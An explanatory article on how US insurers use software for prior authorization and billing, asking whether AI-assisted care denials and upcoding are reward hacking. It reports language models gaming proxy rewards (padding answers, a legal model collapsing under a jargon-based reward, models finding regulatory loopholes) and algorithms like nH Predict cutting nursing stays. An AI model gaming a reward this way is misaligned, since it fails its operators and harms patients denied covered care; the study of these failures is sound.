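# Insurance Denials and Medical Upcoding by AI as Real-World Reward Hacking

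## Who pays whom: prior authorization, billing codes and the incentives behind them

American health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for. Insurers, hospitals and clinics also use software to find diagnoses that raise their payments. In both cases the software works with a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure. The proxy may be the days of nursing care a patient will probably need, the spending a review avoided, or the diagnoses in a medical record. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system improves a proxy while the thing people wanted from it gets worse. Whether that term fits refused care and inflated billing depends on who set the targets and what they hoped to gain, which in turn depends on how money moves through American health care.

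The best-documented cases are American because lawsuits and public inquiries there have made company documents public. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages from three large insurers (UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS) for its majority staff's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Federal rules also require many insurers to publish how often they refuse requests. A lack of such documents in other countries is not evidence that insurers there behave differently.

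### Two ways of paying for the same patient

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. It had 69 million beneficiaries in August 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, 2025). In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing facilities directly. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer receives a fixed sum for each member and must pay for that member's care out of it. Medicare Advantage now has 35 million members, or 55% of the people eligible, up from 19% in 2007 (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group, the parent of UnitedHealthcare, has 26% of those members and Humana has 20%.

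Traditional Medicare is largely a fee-for-service system, in which a provider's income depends on how many services it provides and how the bill describes them. A second scan brings in money whether or not it helps the patient, and a visit billed as complex pays more than the same visit billed as simple. Capitation, a fixed payment per member, reverses the incentive for the insurer, because every service is a cost and the plan keeps what it does not spend, up to a legal limit. This rewards a plan for keeping its members out of hospital, but also for refusing to pay for hospital care they need.

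The payment does not depend on the care a member later receives, but it does vary by member. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays more for members whose age, sex and recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, since plans would otherwise lose money on sick members. An insurer can therefore raise its margin by spending less on a member's care or by recording more illnesses for that member.

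When an eighty-year-old woman cannot yet walk safely after surgery for a broken hip, her hospital doctors may want her to spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and therapy. If she has traditional Medicare, she moves once the doctors order the care and a facility accepts her, and the facility bills Medicare afterwards. The average payment for such a stay was $16,000 in 2023, according to a Medicare figure cited in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF. Medicare pays the facility by the day, so the facility gains from a longer stay. Medicare pays the hospital a set amount for most admissions, so the hospital gains from an early discharge. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of any days she does not need.

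If she belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the insurer will probably have to approve a stay in a skilled nursing facility before it begins. KFF found that 95% of members are in plans that require this approval, called prior authorization. The plan spends far less if it refuses and she goes home with visits from a nurse than if it pays for the stay. She may instead wait in the hospital while her family contests the decision, and many plans charge members for each hospital day. Federal inspectors cited by KFF found that a first refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Only the insurer saves money when it refuses, since the hospital has a bed it cannot use and the facility has lost a patient.

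### How an insurer decides a request

The doctor or hospital staff usually file the prior authorization request, sending the insurer the diagnosis, the proposed treatment and the clinical notes through an online portal or sometimes by fax. The patient or her representative may also file one, under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven calendar days to answer a standard request, down from 14. They have 72 hours to answer an expedited request, which is for cases where waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

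Software often sorts requests before a clinician sees them. A typical program compares each request with the insurer's coverage criteria, clears those that plainly meet them and passes the rest to a nurse or doctor. In a survey of insurers that the Congressional Research Service cites, 70% either used artificial intelligence in prior authorization or planned to within three years. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers took about one day to answer the median standard request in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which attributes the speed partly to such technology.

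Under the regulation, a physician or another suitably qualified health professional must review any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary before the insurer issues the denial. This includes partial denials, such as approving only ten of fourteen therapy sessions. The regulation does not require this review for approvals, so a program may approve a request on its own.

After a denial, the provider can often resubmit the request with fuller records or argue the case with a doctor who works for the insurer. A formal appeal goes first to the plan, and if the plan upholds its denial, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer. PocketLaw's *Grievances, Organization Determinations and Appeals* lists the later stages as an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and the federal courts. Few patients appeal, and a judge's ruling next year is of little use to someone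 who needs a nursing bed this week.

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of those denials. For 2025, figures from the six largest insurers average to a denial rate of 12% for standard requests. KFF weighted that average by each insurer's membership, whereas the 2024 rate counts every request equally, so the difference does not show that the denial rate rose by more than half in a year. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer, requires few approvals per member and denies a high share of requests, so weighting by membership raises the average.

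Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization. It completed about 628,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024, or roughly two per hundred beneficiaries, compared with 170 per hundred in Medicare Advantage. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of the requests it reviewed, a higher rate than Medicare Advantage's. This is hard to interpret as traditional Medicare being stricter, because CMS requires prior authorization only for a short list of services with a history of unnecessary use or improper payment.

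### The case for review in advance

Fee-for-service payment does little to stop unnecessary and fraudulent care. Skin substitutes, products that clinicians apply to chronic wounds, are an extreme example. Traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), and federal inspectors found unusual billing patterns and several instances of fraud. Needless treatment also exposes patients to complications. KFF calls prior authorization "one of the few tools" insurers have for managing the use of care.

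The better evidence that prior authorization can work comes from ambulance trips. In 2014 CMS began requiring it in some states for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency trips. The program saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, and CMS extended it nationwide after it met the legal conditions on cost and quality of care. Skin substitutes are a weaker argument for review than the totals suggest. Their average price per service rose by 820% over those five years while use rose by 84%, and a reviewer who judges whether a wound needs a graft cannot change the graft's price. CMS expects the fixed rate it introduced in January 2026 to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. Even so, it included them in WISeR, its pilot of AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare.

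Prior authorization takes staff time and delays care, and about seven in ten insured adults call it a burden. But the dispute over Medicare Advantage is more about the standard insurers apply when they review care than about whether they should review it. Federal regulations in the eCFR require a plan to cover the services that traditional Medicare covers (hospice care is the main exception) and to use traditional Medicare's criteria, including those for skilled nursing facilities. The plan may not deny a basic benefit on other grounds. It may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them along with the evidence behind them. Its decision must also take account of the patient's history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

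A plan may therefore lawfully save money through review only by denying care that traditional Medicare would not have covered either. That limit is blurry in practice because coverage depends mainly on whether a service is "reasonable and necessary". Two honest doctors can disagree about whether a patient needs another week of therapy, and the insurer, which has money at stake, makes the first decision.

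### How a visit becomes a bill

Payment for a doctor's visit starts with the clinician's note, which records what she found and did. The clinician, a professional coder or a program then translates the note into standard codes for the services and the patient's conditions. The provider sends the codes to the payer on a claim, and the payer's software checks the claim for errors and usually pays it. The payer seldom reads the note at this stage, but an auditor may ask for it months or years later to see whether it supports the codes.

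That check is weak because the auditor compares the code with the note and cannot go back to examine the patient. If the note records a condition in the right words, the code will probably stand, even if the condition didn't affect the patient's treatment. A code for a real illness will fail if the doctor forgot to write the illness down. Anyone who can influence the note can therefore influence both the payment and the later audit.

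In Medicare Advantage, CMS also uses diagnosis codes to calculate future payments to the plan. *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (American Institutes for Research, 2026) describes insurers building prompts into medical record software, rewarding doctors for thorough documentation, and searching old charts for conditions that could raise a member's risk score. Each of these practices may uncover a diagnosis that a doctor missed, but it may also lead to upcoding, which is recording more or graver illness than the patient's condition supports. The plan receives the same payment in either case unless an auditor challenges the code.

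### What an insurer may keep

Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Requirements for a Minimum Medical Loss Ratio*, a Medicare Advantage insurer must spend at least 85% of the revenue from each contract on care and on improving its quality, with some adjustments for taxes, fees and small contracts. The share it spends is its medical loss ratio. An insurer that falls short must repay CMS its revenue from the contract multiplied by the gap between 0.85 and its actual ratio. After three consecutive years below 85%, it cannot enroll new members under that contract for a time, and after five, CMS terminates the contract. Most of the cost of reviewing requests does not count as care, so insurers pay for it mainly out of the remaining 15%.

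Suppose a plan receives $1,200 per member per month and spends $1,080 of it, or 90%, on care. If it refuses care worth $60, it keeps the $60 and its spending falls to exactly the 85% minimum. If it refuses another $20 worth, it owes CMS that $20 and gains nothing. The rule thus removes the profit only from denials that take spending below 85%. Some plans have incurred the rule's penalties. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts eight that have lost the right to enroll new members since 2020, four of them UnitedHealthcare's.

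Another weakness of a percentage limit is that the amount a plan may keep grows with what CMS pays it. In AIR's example, the plan with $1,200 per member may keep at most $180 for administration and profit. If its members' average risk score rises from 1.0 to 1.2, CMS pays $1,440 and the plan may keep $216. A plan already at the limit cannot earn more by denying care, but it can by recording its members as sicker. AIR therefore warns that raising the 85% minimum would strengthen the incentive to code intensively.

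Insurers that own medical practices have a third option. Money that a plan pays to its parent company's doctors counts as spending on care, even if part of it ends up as the parent's profit. UnitedHealth Group employs or has ties to about 90,000 physicians, a tenth of the US total, many of them through its subsidiary Optum. Brookings found that 17% of UnitedHealthcare's spending went to related businesses in 2019, more than double the share in 2016. Healthcare Dive reports on a later study of 2024 prices for common and costly procedures, which found that UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than rival insurers did and paid other practices 38% more, a relative premium of 17% for Optum. One of the researchers told the Brown University School of Public Health (2025) that this lets an insurer meet the spending rule "on paper". However, the prices were for commercial members, whose plans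 have a similar rule, and a price gap alone does not establish the motive.

Coding can also change when an insurer buys a medical practice. *Aligning Incentives or Gaming the System* (Grasley and Guido, 2025) studies a Colorado practice that an insurer bought in 2017. It compares the practice's patients on that insurer's Medicare Advantage plan with its patients who had other insurers, assuming that the health of the two groups changed in the same way. After the purchase, diagnosis-based payments for the insurer's own members rose by $998 to $1,805 per patient per year, or about 30%. Diagnostic procedures such as blood tests increased about five times as much as treatments did. The data could not show whether doctors had begun to overdiagnose or had previously underdiagnosed, but the smaller increase in treatments makes it unlikely that a greater need for care explains the rise.

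The same purchase also saved money on commercial patients, for whom no such payment depends on a diagnosis. The practice sent them to cheaper specialists, which saved about $300 per inpatient referral. Grasley and Guido found that coding also rose at practices the insurer had not bought but had moved to a fixed payment per patient, and that this rise was statistically indistinguishable from the one at the practice it owned. Some members of Congress have proposed banning insurers from owning medical practices, but a ban would leave those fixed-payment contracts in place.

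## What reward hacking means when the operator and the patient want different things

The Colorado practice that Grasley and Guido studied recorded more diagnoses after an insurer bought it, and Medicare's payment formula rewarded the insurer for them. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how strictly one defines the term and whose goal one treats as the true one. Computer scientists have defined the term in some detail but have given less attention to whose goal counts, because in a laboratory the people who set the target are usually the ones who wanted the result.

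### When a proxy counts as hacked

The formal definitions come from reinforcement learning, which trains software by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. In this field a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, so an insurer's practice for approving and refusing requests is also a policy. Each policy has an expected proxy reward, which is its average score on the measure in use, and an expected true reward, which is its average score on what people actually want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. If P stands for expected proxy reward and T for expected true reward, a proxy is hackable when there are two available policies, A and B, such that

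P(B) > P(A) and T(B) < T(A).

In words, some change of policy improves the score and makes the real result worse.

Suppose an insurer receives 100 requests for nursing facility stays. Eighty of the patients need the stay and 20 do not. The insurer judges its reviewers by how much money they save, at $16,000 per refused stay. Let the true reward be +1 for refusing a stay the patient doesn't need, −3 for refusing one the patient needs, and zero for any approval.

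| Review policy | Unneeded stays refused | Needed stays refused | Spending averted (proxy) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 1 | $160,000 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Aggressive | 15 | 15 | $480,000 | 15 − 45 = −30 |

Moving from careful to aggressive review triples the proxy, spending averted, and turns a benefit into a harm, so the proxy is hackable. The penalty of three is a value judgment, but the result does not depend on it. Aggressive review is worse than careful review whenever a wrong refusal does at least half as much harm as a right one does good.

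Most proxies are hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may choose among all possible policies, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or is useless because it gives every policy the same score. Other safe proxies exist when the list of policies is finite, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects, but they are easy to miss. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe because it will then prefer cleaning only the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen. Rewarding a system for averted spending has the same fault, since it leaves out whether the patient recovers.

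A hackable proxy may still do no harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues stress this, citing experiments in which optimizing a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A hackable target is therefore very weak evidence of what an insurer's software has done.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is closer to actual harm. People choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under the behavior they are used to, so the definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a "base policy", such as existing practice. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the nursing example, if careful review is the base policy, the correlation between money averted and true reward across its 100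 decisions is 0.43. Under aggressive review the correlation is −0.39, and the true reward is far lower than under careful review. An insurer that arrived at aggressive review by trying to increase the money averted has therefore hacked its proxy.

Both parts of this definition matter for insurance. The correlation requirement rules out measures that never tracked the goal. A system that optimizes the opposite of what patients need will hurt them, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call that reward hacking, because nobody could have mistaken its measure for a reasonable proxy. The definition also compares a system with a base policy, so whether a program counts as reward hacking depends on which base policy is chosen. A program that refused 12 unneeded stays and three needed ones would score 3. That is lower than the careful reviewers' score but higher than the 2 that reviewers would score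 if they made two mistakes in ten refusals. An insurer that compares a program with its own past reviewers may honestly reach a different answer from a patient who compares it with traditional Medicare.

Laidlaw and colleagues also set cost against health in a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, where a program decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The base policy scored about −73,000 on health, where zero would be best, and a program trained directly on health scored −43,000. The program trained on the proxy scored −599,000. They also show that a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision and still push glucose far outside the healthy range over time, so someone who audited single doses could miss the problem.

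### Goodhart's law and the pressure to optimize

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, review the evidence from language models and explain why stronger optimization makes the problem worse. A measure compresses many qualities into one number, so good and bad work can receive the same score. Early in training, higher scores usually go with better work. Stronger optimization pushes the system towards outputs that were rare in the data behind the measure, where the score may reward something superficial. For example, human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so models trained on their ratings learn to pad.

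Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a small language model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. This proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. Most of the fall came from missing answers and had little to do with legal ability. The answers grew until they reached the length limit, and in about nine out of ten cases the model never gave a yes or no in the required form.

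The true reward often rises before it falls. In the nursing example, an insurer that starts by approving everything scores zero, gains by reviewing carefully, and then loses by reviewing aggressively. A good first year is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe to push further. The gap will grow faster in some cases than in others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, does not infer a general effect of model size from published rates of reward hacking. It argues that the term covers several mechanisms that researchers should not combine into one rate.

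*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a well-known division of Goodhart's law into four variants, two of which bear directly on medical billing. In the causal variant, changing the measure does not change what it measures; for example, a new diagnosis code does not make a patient sicker. In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the measure on purpose. In the paper's interpretation, the research shows that the gap between a proxy and the intended goal is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimizer's intent. A bad proxy can do damage even when the people using it are honest, though intent still matters for deciding who is responsible and how to fix the problem.

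### Three objectives and two gaps

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes the true reward as one "that we would be happy to optimize". In an experiment, "we" are the researchers, but health insurance has at least three objectives: the number the system optimizes, what the operator wants, and what patients, taxpayers or the law require.

Reward hacking, in the narrow sense, occurs when a system improves the number without achieving what the operator wants. This harms the operator, who chose the target, just as it harms the designer of the padding language model. When the operator's goal conflicts with what patients, taxpayers or the law require, there is a conflict of interest, and the system may faithfully pursue the operator's goal.

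Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make nearly the same distinction. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out race because he wants to avoid bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and makes biased choices anyway, so direct alignment has failed. In another, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. He learns that it increases political polarization but does not change his approach. The model does what he asked, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

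The same software can work against an insurer's goals with some patients and serve those goals at the expense of others. nH Predict, for instance, forecasts how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. If an insurer cut stays to match the forecasts and then spent more on readmissions than it had saved, relying on the software would have defeated the insurer's own purpose. If the insurer saved money while patients lost care that Medicare covers, the software would have served it well.

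How the operator responds to learning of the harm is probably the best evidence of which gap caused it. An operator that changes the system to its own disadvantage very likely did not want the result, and one that leaves the system alone has at least accepted it. This evidence is missing when the operator avoids learning of the harm, for example when an insurer never checks what happened to the patients it refused. Internal targets and bonuses are also evidence.

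The demands of patients, taxpayers and the law do not form a single goal either. A patient may want another week in a facility that taxpayers would rather not fund. Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can satisfy every interest, and look instead for outcomes that society can at least rank. Medicare Advantage has a rough standard of this kind, since a plan must cover what traditional Medicare covers. A plan that refuses such care breaks the rule even if refusing helps its finances.

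### Whether gaming a payment rule is reward hacking

The term arguably fits both situations if we treat society as the designer. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulations have the same structure as reward functions, in that they set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but leave part of their purpose unstated. In simulated institutions, language models trained only to maximize their outcomes rediscovered most of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed, without being told to look for them. A company under pressure to earn more is also searching rules of this kind for ways to do so.

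Medicare's payments to private plans are close to what Laidlaw and colleagues describe, with CMS as the designer and the plan as the optimizer. Under ordinary record-keeping, diagnosis codes are a reasonable proxy for what a plan's members will cost. They become a worse proxy when plans search old charts for codes that raise their payments. Economists have long studied such situations as the principal–agent problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the design of reward functions as closely related to this problem. Skalse and colleagues open with one example from software, a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing, and one from institutions, universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective.

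The case against using the term "reward hacking" here is that it hides human choice. It suggests an accident in which a machine found a trick nobody intended. But an executive who knows that a target leads to wrongful denials and keeps it because it is profitable has made a decision, and the law has other names for such decisions, including bad faith and fraud. Liu and colleagues recognize this danger. They open with a line from the Chinese philosopher Mengzi about a man who stabs someone and blames the weapon, and add that nobody can dismiss an outcome by blaming the instrument.

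Whether these cases are called reward hacking also affects the remedy. If a target fails to capture what the operator wants, a better target helps, and the operator has reason to adopt it. If the operator profits from the harm, a more accurate model may only make refusing care more profitable, and the remedy has to come from payment rules or enforcement. A technical objection to the term is that an insurer may never have intended avoided spending as a proxy for patients' welfare, in which case it did not fail as one.

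Both sides have a point, and much of the disagreement goes away once we specify whose proxy is being hacked. A plan that records illnesses its members do not have is hacking Medicare's proxy, with software as its tool. Saying only that "the AI hacked its reward" leaves out the plan. The analogy is weaker for denials, because the government pays insurers a fixed sum rather than an amount based on a score for good denials. It also forbids them to withhold covered care, so an insurer that does so is breaking a rule more than exploiting a gap in one.

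### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known study of a faulty proxy in American health care is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined software that health systems and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. PBS identified the software as Impact Pro, with an estimated reach of 100 million Americans, and KFF Health News named its maker as Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary. Nobody designed the software to refuse care, and a low score did not take away any treatment, but it kept a patient off the list for additional help.

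The researchers had unusual access to the program's inputs, scores and objective. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The program gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital's health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

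Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Since a count of diagnoses depends on who gets diagnosed, the researchers also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which were also worse for Black patients at equal scores. They then simulated a fairer list by swapping healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

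The cause was the target, which was a patient's costs the following year. The program predicted those costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to discrimination by doctors, lower trust in medicine, and barriers such as transport, work and child care. When a group receives less care than it needs, even a perfect forecast of its costs understates its illness.

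To test this, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
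| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

These numbers meet the condition of Skalse and colleagues if need is measured by chronic conditions. Switching from the model that predicts illness to the one that predicts total cost captures more spending and less illness. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the study as an example of real-world harm from reward hacking, as does *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). It is less clear that the program meets Laidlaw's definition, because the study compared cost with better targets but did not measure how well health systems chose patients before they had a score.

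According to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was only one of many inputs and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The study's figures give this reply little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and choosing the sickest among them would have given 26.9%.

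Even so, the maker responded as a company might when its target has failed to measure what it wanted. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers, who were unpaid, on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The original choice of cost was understandable, since the care programs aimed partly to save money and the whole industry used the same target. The case is therefore only partly an example of a target failing its operator, because some of what the cost model found was what its buyers wanted.

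The 84% figure comes from a test on stored data, and the researchers described wider use of the fix as a goal for a later version. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the algorithm after the study appeared, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. In 2020 the consulting firm Milliman tested two of its own models for Medicare patients against the study's definition and reported no sign of racial bias. Those models use recorded diagnoses rather than cost as an input, but they still depend on patients having seen a doctor.

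*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* used the case to examine how the choice of inputs, as well as the choice of target, affects which patients a score selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* also used it, to test a method for detecting a distorted target before anyone relies on it. With the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method could identify which of the study's three targets would produce the least bias. An operator can therefore check its proxy for this fault with a fairly small sample.

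## Predicted length of stay as a limit on nursing care: nH Predict

Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, bought naviHealth in May 2020. NaviHealth reviews care after hospital stays for UnitedHealthcare, Humana and other Medicare Advantage insurers. Its program nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility. Former employees and patients' families say that naviHealth treated these estimates as cutoff dates for payment. UnitedHealth denies this, and the dispute has been in federal court since November 2023.

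Much of the public evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, whose 2023 articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They trace naviHealth to Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush and later bought a small data firm for its algorithm. NaviHealth offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and to share the savings with the insurer. This addressed a real problem, because nursing homes had long profited by keeping patients as long as possible, while most people would rather recover at home. UnitedHealth bought the company for $2.5 billion. A 2022 paper by Optum authors reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. By 2023, naviHealth's clients insured more than 15 million people, about half of all Medicare Advantage members.

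### How the program makes a forecast

A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation. The coordinator also answers questions about what the patient can do, such as eat with a spoon, understand a newspaper or get to the toilet without help. The program then looks for similar people in a database of about six million past patients and produces a six-page report. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the report's estimates of the patient's length of stay, amount of therapy, gains in function, need for help afterwards and risk of going back to hospital. The report also shows where similar patients went next.

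When Ross and Herman investigated, naviHealth had published no study of how accurate these forecasts were. It had said that its database held records of other Medicare Advantage members, but had not fully described it. The choice of past patients matters because length of stay depends on money as well as health. Obermeyer told the reporters that it is not "some biological variable". Some people leave early because they cannot pay, and others stay longer because nobody can look after them at home. Scully recalled that many patients in private plans used to stay for 20 days, which is also how long traditional Medicare pays in full before charging patients a daily share.

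If the database includes stays that insurers cut short, the program will count those stays as normal recoveries. This is the same fault as using cost as a measure of need. The forecasts may also appear more accurate than they are, because when staff work to discharge patients on the predicted date, the actual stays will match the predictions whether or not the patients were ready.

### Why a typical stay cannot settle coverage

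Medicare covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only there. The patient does not have to be improving. In *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* (2023), Christine Huberty, a lawyer who gives free help to older people in Wisconsin, cites a 2013 settlement under which skilled care also counts if it maintains a patient's condition or slows a decline. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge ruled that patients are entitled to an individual assessment, which blanket rules may not replace.

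A length-of-stay forecast is based on how long similar patients stayed, but coverage depends on whether this patient needs daily skilled care now. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use software to help predict a length of stay but must base the coverage decision on the patient's own circumstances. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the decision.

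Suppose ten patients look alike on admission but need 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 35 days of skilled care. The average is 17 days, so a program that predicts 17 for each of them is exactly right on average. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, it pays for 139 days instead of 170. All 31 lost days come from the four patients who are sicker than average, and the slowest to recover loses 18 of those days. The other six patients get the same care as before, because someone who needs eight days still goes home after eight.

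A more accurate average would not fix this. The program would have to distinguish the 8-day patient from the 35-day patient in advance, and much of the difference may come from an infection or a fall that happens after admission. Some of the difference is already recorded in the patient's chart. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told the Senate about a patient whose forecast was 13.2 days although the doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care.

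The best-documented case is Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes that Ross and Herman reviewed, she was in severe pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed payment for more than three weeks of care. The Senate subcommittee apparently describes the same case without naming the patient, who entered the facility on June 3, 2019.

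Walter's records show that a reviewing doctor at naviHealth cited the forecast as a reason to end coverage. They do not show how often this happened. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, was a naviHealth client, and the denial came almost a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

Huberty's testimony gives some idea of how widely recoveries vary. Two of her clients received denials on day 17. One, with a broken shoulder and a colostomy bag he could not manage with one hand, went home on day 41. The other, who used a wheelchair and had broken her upper arm, went home safely after day 78. Huberty observed that her clients' need for care usually ended about when their doctors had predicted. However, she chose examples of denials she thought were wrong, so her examples do not show how well doctors or insurers predict in general.

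### The 1% target

NaviHealth set a target for how closely stays had to match the forecast, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained. In 2022, care coordinators had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, the limit fell to less than 1%. It applied to the total for a group of patients, so if the program allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay no more than 101.

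Using a total leaves some room for individual differences. In the example above, all ten patients could stay as long as they needed and the total would still match the forecast of 170 days. Real caseloads rarely balance this exactly. One coordinator the reporters visited had 27 patients. If recovery times varied as they do in the example, chance alone would typically move the group's average up or down by about 9%. A coordinator whose patients happened to recover slowly would have to get some of them out early to stay within 1%, even if the program's forecasts were correct on average.

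The 2023 target also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. If naviHealth counted these at their actual length, a patient with a 17-day forecast who returned to hospital after three days would have given her coordinator 14 days to spare. A bad outcome for the patient would then have improved the coordinator's score, which would make the target hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

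Former employees said that managers enforced the target closely, tracking results month by month and asking what had gone wrong when a patient appealed or stayed past the predicted date. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay, and for filing paperwork late. According to one training document, if a nursing home said a patient was not safe to leave, coordinators were to point out that the forecast drew on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the aim was to get nursing homes to supply evidence for a longer stay.

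A care coordinator may approve more days but may not deny them. If she doubts that a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a naviHealth doctor, who decides. The target put pressure on her when she chose between approving and referring, because every extension she approved added to her total. A patient who is still unwell on the predicted date is evidence that the forecast was wrong, but under the target that patient counted against the coordinator, which in effect made the forecast an instruction.

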